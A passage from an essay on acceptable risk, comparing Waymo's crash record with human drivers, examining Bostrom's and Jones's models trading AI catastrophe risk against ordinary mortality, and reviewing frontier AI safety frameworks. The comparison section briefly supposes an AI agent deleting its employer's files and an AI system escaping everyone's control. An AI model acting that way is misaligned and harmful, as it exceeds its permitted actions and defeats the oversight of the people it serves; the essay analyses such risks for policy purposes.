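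The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but didn't think it could set one yet, even though the ordinary risks of driving are unusually well documented. Britain has no large driverless fleet to supply the data, accident rates vary between types of road, and crash statistics arrive only after the government has had to decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The ten draft principles instead describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

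Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed, proposed a simpler test. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission found that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do.

A test based on total deaths can miss an increase in risk to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the risk to cyclists rises by half. Under the British draft, driverless cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so this result would count against them.

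### Waymo's crash record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, compares the crash rate over 56.7 million of these miles with that of human drivers.

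Waymo had to report even a scraped bumper, whereas human drivers often don't call the police after a crash that injures someone. The researchers therefore focused on crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. They used human crash data from the places where Waymo operates, counted only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

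Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did. The 95% confidence interval, the range of reductions reasonably compatible with the data, was 87% to 99%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the government up to the end of 2024. They asked of each one whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined passed this test, even counting the doubtful ones. For Waymo's driverless cars that left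 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which the researchers compared with police-reported crashes in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
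| Being hit from behind | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The cyclist figure that looks worrying is based on three crashes. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 that human drivers would have had.

Some of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. That can't explain all of it, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo's crashes that set off airbags were also 82% rarer.

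The results also apply only to Waymo. Its competitors publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures and covers every company that files reports. But a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes even if its cars crash far too often.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

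Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives a figure of 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers in this respect. The figure assumes that nobody dies. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and its chance of having none would be

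e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

If one person did die, the fleet would have to cover about 435 million miles without a second death to support the same conclusion.

Waymo has nearly reached the first distance but says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant finding on deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes and have none about a third of the time. Waymo had none, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Over 271.3 million miles, the same fleet would average six fatal crashes but have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so even half the expected number could be due to chance.

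The best indirect evidence is Waymo's report that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. It would be surprising if cars that avoid so many serious injuries killed as many people as human drivers do, but it is possible, because a rare fault could cause a few unusually deadly crashes.

### Whose driving sets the baseline

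The relativity objection applies even to this careful comparison. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A driverless car that was as safe as human drivers in San Francisco would therefore have more than three times the injury-crash rate of human drivers in Phoenix.

The San Francisco figure depends on which streets are counted. In the IIHS study, human drivers there had only 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Adjusting for unreported crashes as Waymo does raises this to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's baseline of 6.71. The same adjustment brings the two sources almost into agreement for Phoenix and Los Angeles. The gap in San Francisco probably comes mostly from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's choice seems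 fairer, since a car on a difficult street should be compared with other cars there. But Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city is 90% below its own baseline and only about 64% below the adjusted IIHS one.

Another possible reference group is people who drive new cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, cites an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars. Together, these figures imply that drivers of new cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. A driverless car with 10% fewer injury claims than drivers in general would therefore meet a standard based on all drivers but not one based on drivers of new cars.

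Sober, attentive drivers would be the closest match to the British standard, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and account for 30% of the deaths. The death rate per mile for sober drivers would then be 0.70/0.98, or about 71% of the overall rate. A driverless car that was 20% safer than average would have a death rate of 80% of the overall rate, making it more dangerous than a sober driver.

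Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe". They think it is legitimate to compare the car with either how well people actually drive or how well they could. Streetsblog USA (2026), a transport news site, went further, calling the bar set by human drivers "way too low" in a headline. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road-safety offices makes the opposite complaint, that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths human drivers cause.

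The average human driver is the right benchmark for deciding whether driverless taxis would save lives if they replaced the drivers now on the road, including the drunk ones. A passenger choosing between the taxi and her own sober driving needs a stricter benchmark. Waymo's lead over human drivers is large enough that the choice of benchmark hardly affects the verdict, at least for injuries, but it would matter a great deal for a company whose cars were only slightly better than average.

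### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people about the risks they would accept on the road. The respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China (Insurance Journal, 2018). Half, chosen at random, answered questions about human-driven vehicles, and the other half answered questions about self-driving ones. Each question gave a death rate, per distance driven or per number of people, and respondents chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

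The researchers then worked out how acceptance fell as risk rose for each kind of vehicle, and compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept. People would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. To be broadly acceptable, self-driving vehicles had to be about a hundred times safer than present traffic.

This method has an advantage over asking people directly how much safer a driverless car should be. No respondent compared driverless cars with human-driven ones, so nobody could just name an impressive number. But a convenience sample from one city can't represent people worldwide. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called the results inconclusive and hoped to repeat the survey in more countries.

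According to Waymo's own figures, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers for injury crashes, which would meet the lower standard. According to the IIHS figure for all reportable crashes, they are only about three times as safe, which would not meet it. The survey asked about deaths, which neither figure measures.

More recent British research suggests the same but doesn't give a multiple. *Automated vehicles* describes a DG Cities survey, which found that making driverless cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support, although safety wasn't a priority for many respondents. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, people moderately supported the careful-and-competent standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was above average. In a government consultation on the same standard some years earlier,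 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and several wanted a more ambitious standard.

People therefore seem to want a machine to drive more safely than a person, but by far less than Starr's factor of a thousand for involuntary risks. One reason may be that a driverless taxi poses a familiar kind of danger and passengers choose to get in. Pedestrians don't choose the risk, and a survey that asked them separately might find that they want a stricter standard.

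### Why the baseline works for cars

An everyday baseline is useful for driverless cars because the AI system does something people already do and can cause the same harms, so nobody has to weigh a crash against a different kind of loss. There are also plenty of data, at least on injuries. Driverless trips mostly replace human-driven ones, so Freedman's replacement argument works fairly well here. If Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, injury crashes would increase only if more than five and a half driverless miles replaced each human-driven mile.

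Accidents also happen one at a time, and a company can take its cars off the road. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes eventually shut down. These accidents were terrible, but they didn't threaten society's survival, so society could learn from them.

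Even driverless cars only partly meet these last two conditions. A fleet runs on shared software, so a bad update or a successful hack could make thousands of cars fail together, and years of data on separate crashes would be little help in estimating that danger. The British government leaves cyber security to other rules instead of including it in the comparison with human drivers.

The same conditions can be applied to other kinds of AI risk:

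| Condition | Driverless cars | Misuse of frontier AI | Loss of control over AI | Chatbot errors in medicine or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same activity | Yes | Partly, for existing crimes | No | Yes |
| Same kind of harm | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
| Plentiful data | Yes, except on deaths | Only for common crimes | No | Possible to collect |
| Separate accidents | Mostly | Not for a pandemic | No | Mostly |
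| Recall possible | Yes | Not once a model is public | Perhaps not | Usually |

Whether AI misuse can be measured against a human baseline, as driverless cars are, depends on the crime. People committed fraud and broke into computers long before AI, so a regulator can check whether losses rise after a new model is released. But criminals, unlike road hazards, look for weaknesses and improve with practice. A model's good record in its first year may only mean that they haven't yet learned to exploit it. For an engineered pandemic, a good record is even weaker evidence of safety, because a single success could outweigh any number of harmless years. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download also can't get the copies back.

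The comparison with humans fits loss of control worst. An AI agent that deletes its employer's files can be compared with a careless or disgruntled employee, and companies could collect figures on both. But no human activity resembles an AI system escaping everyone's control, and there is no record of past cases. Even with cars, test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety before release, Kalra and Paddock concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, because it could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo got its evidence by putting cars on the road in a few cities and counting the crashes. A developer can't use that method for an accident that nobody could correct afterwards.

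Everyday errors by chatbots in medicine and law come closest to the driving case. A hospital could give similar patients' records to a chatbot and to its doctors, and count the diagnoses each missed. A law firm could likewise compare missed deadlines or invented citations. Choosing a reference group would be as awkward as it is for driverless cars, because the alternative to the chatbot might be a specialist, an exhausted junior doctor, or a patient searching the web alone. Chatbot errors would also be less independent than car crashes. A doctor who misremembers a dose harms only that doctor's patients, while a popular chatbot could recommend the same wrong dose to thousands of people before anyone noticed, though its developer could then correct the error for all of them at once.

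The bigger obstacle for chatbots is that nobody has to count their errors. A car crash leaves damage, and American rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice at home may never find out that it was bad, and human doctors' mistakes often go unrecorded too. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require mileage figures from every driverless-car company, since crash counts mean little without them. To hold medical chatbots to a human standard, a regulator would need counts of harmful errors and of the consultations in which they could have occurred, for both chatbots and doctors.

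## Models that weigh AI catastrophe against ordinary mortality

An average American's yearly risk of death from all causes is more than seventy times the risk from traffic. Several writers see this ordinary mortality as a reason to accept more risk from AI. They argue that because everyone eventually dies, people could sensibly take a large gamble on a technology that might let them live much longer.

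### Surgery and Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI. They warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom answers that everyone will die without it too. About 170,000 people already die every day.

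Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery. A man with severe heart disease can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthier years. He would be foolish to refuse only because the operation is dangerous. He should also consider how long he would live without it, how much better his life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

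The argument from this analogy goes roughly like this:

1. Without superintelligence, the people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so they would live far longer.
3. Launching one might instead kill everybody.
4. The right choice is the one that gives people now alive the most expected life, allowing for its quality.
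5. Therefore launching it can be right even if the risk is large.

Much depends on the fourth premise, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations for later work.

### How the model reaches 97%

The simplest model in Bostrom's paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes people would live another 40 years on average, which he gets by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

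If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The break-even risk is so high because people would be risking 40 years of remaining life for 1,400 years, which is 35 times as long. A 1 in 35 chance of living 1,400 years is worth 40 years on average, so any better chance of survival would raise life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. That is still higher than an average American's risk of dying in a road accident over 3,000 years.

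Bostrom denies that 97% is a judgment about what risk is acceptable. He says the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level, and that it leaves out many important factors. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. However, the paper's tables of break-even risks are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers understandably took the figure as a recommendation.

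### What distant years are worth

Few people care as much about a year of life in the 31st century as about next year. Bostrom's later models therefore discount the future, usually by 3% a year. We can put the same rate into the launch-or-never model. With a constant yearly risk of death, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is 1 divided by the sum of that risk and the discount rate:

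Without superintelligence: 1 / (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 years.

With superintelligence: 1 / (1/1,400 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6 years.

The break-even risk is then 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. A modest preference for the near future more than halves the original figure, because most of the 1,400 years are far enough away to get little weight.

Extra years may also lose value simply because a person already has so many. Bostrom models this with a curve from health economics, on which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. If we apply the curve to the discounted years, the break-even risk falls again:

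1 − (18.2/32.6)^0.74 ≈ 35%.

Even this curve seems to understate people's aversion to risking their lives. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and the curve also implies that they should refuse. But without discounting, it implies that a woman with 40 years left should accept the toss if heads gave her 103 years. Many people would surely refuse that too, and their break-even risk would be even lower than the curve implies.

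Better lives have the opposite effect. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the 35% would rise to about 61%.

### When to launch

A patient who could have a safer operation next year might do well to wait. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. His formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

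p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + d + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), d is the discount rate, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait without discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait with 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
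|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

When safety research is fast, a short wait is enough to make the launch much safer. When it is very slow and people don't discount the future, waiting loses more lives than it saves. The answer can also depend heavily on the discount rate, as in the first row, where 3% discounting changes it from "launch now" to "wait 29 years".

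The assumed death rate matters just as much. The formula gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so about 22% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait. But most people die old, and the 170,000 daily deaths are about 0.76% of the world's population a year. If we use that rate in the second row, without discounting, an immediate launch makes sense only if the risk is below about 6%, instead of 19%. The best wait grows from about 9 years to between 15 and 20, since the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age. The constant rate simplifies the mathematics but exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

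In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the pace of safety research varies. He expects it to be fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, once they have solved the easier problems. In many of these models, the best policy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing for months or a few years.

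In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom acknowledges that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

Waiting becomes more attractive if ordinary life gets safer. If medicine halved the death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait in the second row of the table, without discounting, would grow from 9 years to 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. If medicine alone achieved the full reduction in mortality expected from superintelligence, superintelligence would offer no extra years, and only a better quality of life could justify any risk. By the same logic, a war or a new disease that made life more dangerous would be a reason to launch sooner.

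### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. In the model, this ratio rises as people get richer, and society should run the AI until it reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

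How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-third chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% total risk of extinction. If the AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, society shouldn't run it at all under either value of γ.

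Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

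In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) explains why: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." Rich people mostly need more time to enjoy what they have. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction, since a person can die from ordinary causes or from extinction.

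Jones's figure of about 25% comes from nearly the same calculation as Bostrom's 97%. His model discounts the future by about 1% a year, and AI cuts annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%. If we ignore consumption, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 discounted years, without AI and 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67, with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. Jones's figure is lower than Bostrom's mainly because he discounts the future and assumes that AI doubles life expectancy instead of multiplying it by 35.

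This model offers a choice between using AI and never using it. Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that produced the results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause of some length is best in certain cases.

Even when a risk is worth taking, it may be worth spending money to reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million at which US agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and spending could remove at most half of it. The best amount to spend on reducing that risk is then 15.8% of national income every year, even if future generations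 count for nothing. Over 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

These results can be consistent with each other. Someone could accept a 25% risk if the only alternative were giving up AI's benefits forever, and still insist on spending heavily to reduce a 1% risk. The British duty to keep reducing risk below the legal maximum follows the same reasoning.

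### People who don't exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who compared AI developers to a reckless taxi driver, objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. He points out that Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. He accuses Bostrom of writing a paper that will convince readers that haste is wise, while leaving himself able to tell critics that he only worked out what follows from one perspective.

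It is perfectly respectable to work out what follows from one moral view, and Bostrom says in the abstract that this is what he is doing. But leaving out future people has an enormous effect on the answer. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 130 million people will be born each year and live for 73 years, with or without superintelligence. If we count their lives equally with ours and ignore discounting, a thousand more years of births adds about 1,160 years of life for each person now alive. The break-even risk becomes

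(1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + 1,160) ≈ 53%.

If humanity would otherwise last a million years, the break-even risk is about 0.1%. Someone who expects humanity to destroy itself soon without superintelligence would get a higher figure, because humanity would have less to lose.

Jones does count future people, but in his model including them doesn't always favour caution. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to over 90%, because every later generation gets the longer lives. This result depends on the death rate staying at 1% forever without AI. If slower medical research would halve it within a century or two anyway, most of those later generations would lose nothing if we were cautious.

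Most governments care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future, as Bostrom could point out, but living people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström complains that the paper considers people's concern for their living relatives and friends but not for future generations. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. The Australian survey gives him some support, since half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe despite the offer of longer lives.

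In these models, a shared catastrophe also counts the same as scattered deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people disagree and might want stricter limits. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the launch-or-never model also implies that it would be better to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous, even though it would leave survivors and extinction would not.

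Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that a lottery leaves winners and losers very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that expected lifespan can't settle the matter, and a critic may use other moral considerations of the same kind against the launch.

### Doubts about the longer lives

Premise 2 of the surgery argument is a strong assumption, because superintelligence could make very long lives possible without everyone getting them. If only one person in ten got them, the average would still be 176 years. Under the model, launching would therefore still be the better choice at any risk below 77%, even though the other nine would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

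The treatments might also come slowly. If they came 20 years after the launch, the 44% break-even risk in the discounted model would fall to about 21%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do, will delay its large economic benefits. The same weak links may bring the dangers forward, because a criminal needs to break only one link in a chain, such as the financial system or a virology lab.

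Researchers might also extend people's lives without superintelligence, by developing treatments for ageing with ordinary methods or with much less dangerous specialised AI systems. If this gave people now alive an even chance of reaching 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years, and the undiscounted break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom calculates how a medical breakthrough would change the best launch date, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. This is a serious gap, because his argument's main advantage over the Russian roulette analogy is that it compares the real alternatives.

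Bostrom points out that delay has its own dangers. A ban might push AI research into secret military programmes or into the least cooperative countries, last long after the danger had passed, or need a police state to enforce it. These possibilities matter for the choice between launching and waiting, but none of his formulas includes them, and most are at least as hard to estimate as the risk from AI itself.

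### Capping a risk and trading it for a gain

The minimal-risk standard uses the risks of daily life to cap the risk that researchers may add, for other people's benefit, to a healthy child who stands to gain nothing. Those risks set the cap because they are supposed to be small. Bostrom's models, by contrast, treat the risks of daily life as a large problem that superintelligence might solve. The people who face the new risk are also supposed to receive the gain, so the models set no fixed cap, and the acceptable risk rises with the size of the gain.

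The US rules on research with children already cover this kind of trade-off. Studies that offer a prospect of direct benefit must compare well with the alternatives. By that standard, a developer who used Bostrom's argument would have to show that the launch was at least as good as waiting or using other ways of lengthening life, not just that everybody dies eventually.

The developer would still lack permission. Surgeons don't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen their life. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom could reply that his paper is about the best time to launch, and that who may decide is a separate question. But the surgery analogy is persuasive partly because we imagine the patient choosing the operation.

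### Old and young patients

The relativity objection also applies here, because the results depend on how long a person would otherwise live. If superintelligence added 20 years to each person's life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 10/30, or about 67%, for a man with 10 years left and 1 − 60/80, or 25%, for a woman with 60. Under the timing formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, he should want a launch within about four months, while she should want to wait nearly 13 years.

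In one respect, these differences are easier to defend than a looser risk limit for people who live near dangerous roads. A dying patient has less to lose from a risky treatment and more to gain, so doctors may offer it to him and not to a healthy person. But doctors can treat him without exposing anyone else to the risk, whereas an AI launch that went wrong could kill everyone. Any launch date early enough to help an old man would therefore expose a young woman to a risk she has good reason to refuse.

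Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. If a government gave extra weight to the worst off, as some moral theories recommend, the best launch date would be earlier. But a government could also hold that everyone deserves about 70 years of life and that further years matter much less, which would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that years after 70 seem less valuable only because old people are now so often ill and lonely.

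The average of 40 years hides these disagreements. It also makes the permitted risk depend on how badly people live now. If a government let its hospitals decay, its citizens would have fewer years left, and the model would permit a greater risk from AI, even though repairing the hospitals would serve them better.

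## Current frontier AI thresholds put to the same tests

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks for keeping their most advanced models from causing a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve and found that no company had stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. Bostrom and Jones calculate a figure that someone could compare with the risk of driving, but most current rules for frontier AI contain no such figure.

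Each of the three objections to minimal risk can be turned into a question about any threshold. Whose baseline does the threshold use? Does it limit total and shared harm across people, models and companies? Would two assessors applying it to the same model reach the same verdict?

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds above which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. The companies mostly chose capabilities. Other companies joined later. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework by the time of the scoring.

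The commitments left each company to decide what "intolerable" meant, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government. Stelling and colleagues gave the companies almost no credit for seeking outside guidance on this question or for explaining why their answers differed from industry norms.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried to define "intolerable" more precisely in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They cover eight kinds of risk, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. Since data are scarce, they recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do without it. This comparison works well for toxin-making, where researchers can give one group of students the model and another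 only a search engine, but less well for economic disruption, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI.

### Three ways to choose a level of risk

Koessler and colleagues identify three main ways regulators have set an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can use an everyday baseline (the risks people already take in activities such as driving), copy the limits of other industries, or weigh costs against benefits.

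Most regulators appear to have copied from each other, which may be why so many of them use the same limit for one person, a 1 in a million chance of death a year. If they did copy it, their agreement is only weak evidence that the limit is right.

Few regulators have weighed costs and benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators started from aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit to society, and applied the same ratio to ships. To illustrate with invented figures, if airlines earn $5 billion for each death, a shipping business that earns $500 million a year would be allowed one death every ten years.

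Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this third approach because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. But they doubt that revenue would be a good measure of those benefits, since it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. Using revenue would also let a company cause more deaths simply because it sold more.

They advise using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not letting risk estimates alone determine them. Setting a risk threshold in advance keeps a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Kent complained that the collider physicists had done this. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets a company spend its safety budget consistently. Otherwise it might guard heavily against cyberattacks and lightly against a more dangerous biological risk.

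However, a firm limit rewards low estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, such as how likely terrorists are to acquire a pathogen and how likely they are to produce enough of it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the final answer. The period a limit covers also matters. Twelve months suits a company's business cycle but could miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

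They also think regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but for now companies mostly set their own.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of AI capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

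Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains why. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses while others with weaker protections carry on, the world may end up less safe. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

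Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months instead of setting a fixed limit. For each threat, it must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is the cost-benefit method without a number. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. In some cases outside reviewers must examine the report, and they publish their criticisms, but they have no veto, so they have less power than an institutional review board, which can stop a study.

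OpenAI has two frameworks that define grave harm differently. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation of its approach. The two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 20 in deaths and 100 in money, and neither comes with a maximum probability.

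For most risks, the newer framework sorts models into three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for biological weapons, for instance, if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. It may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out.

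For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Asking whether a capability can be ruled out is a sensible way to handle doubt, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wanted. But people can disagree about whether a capability has been ruled out, and here the developer makes that judgement.

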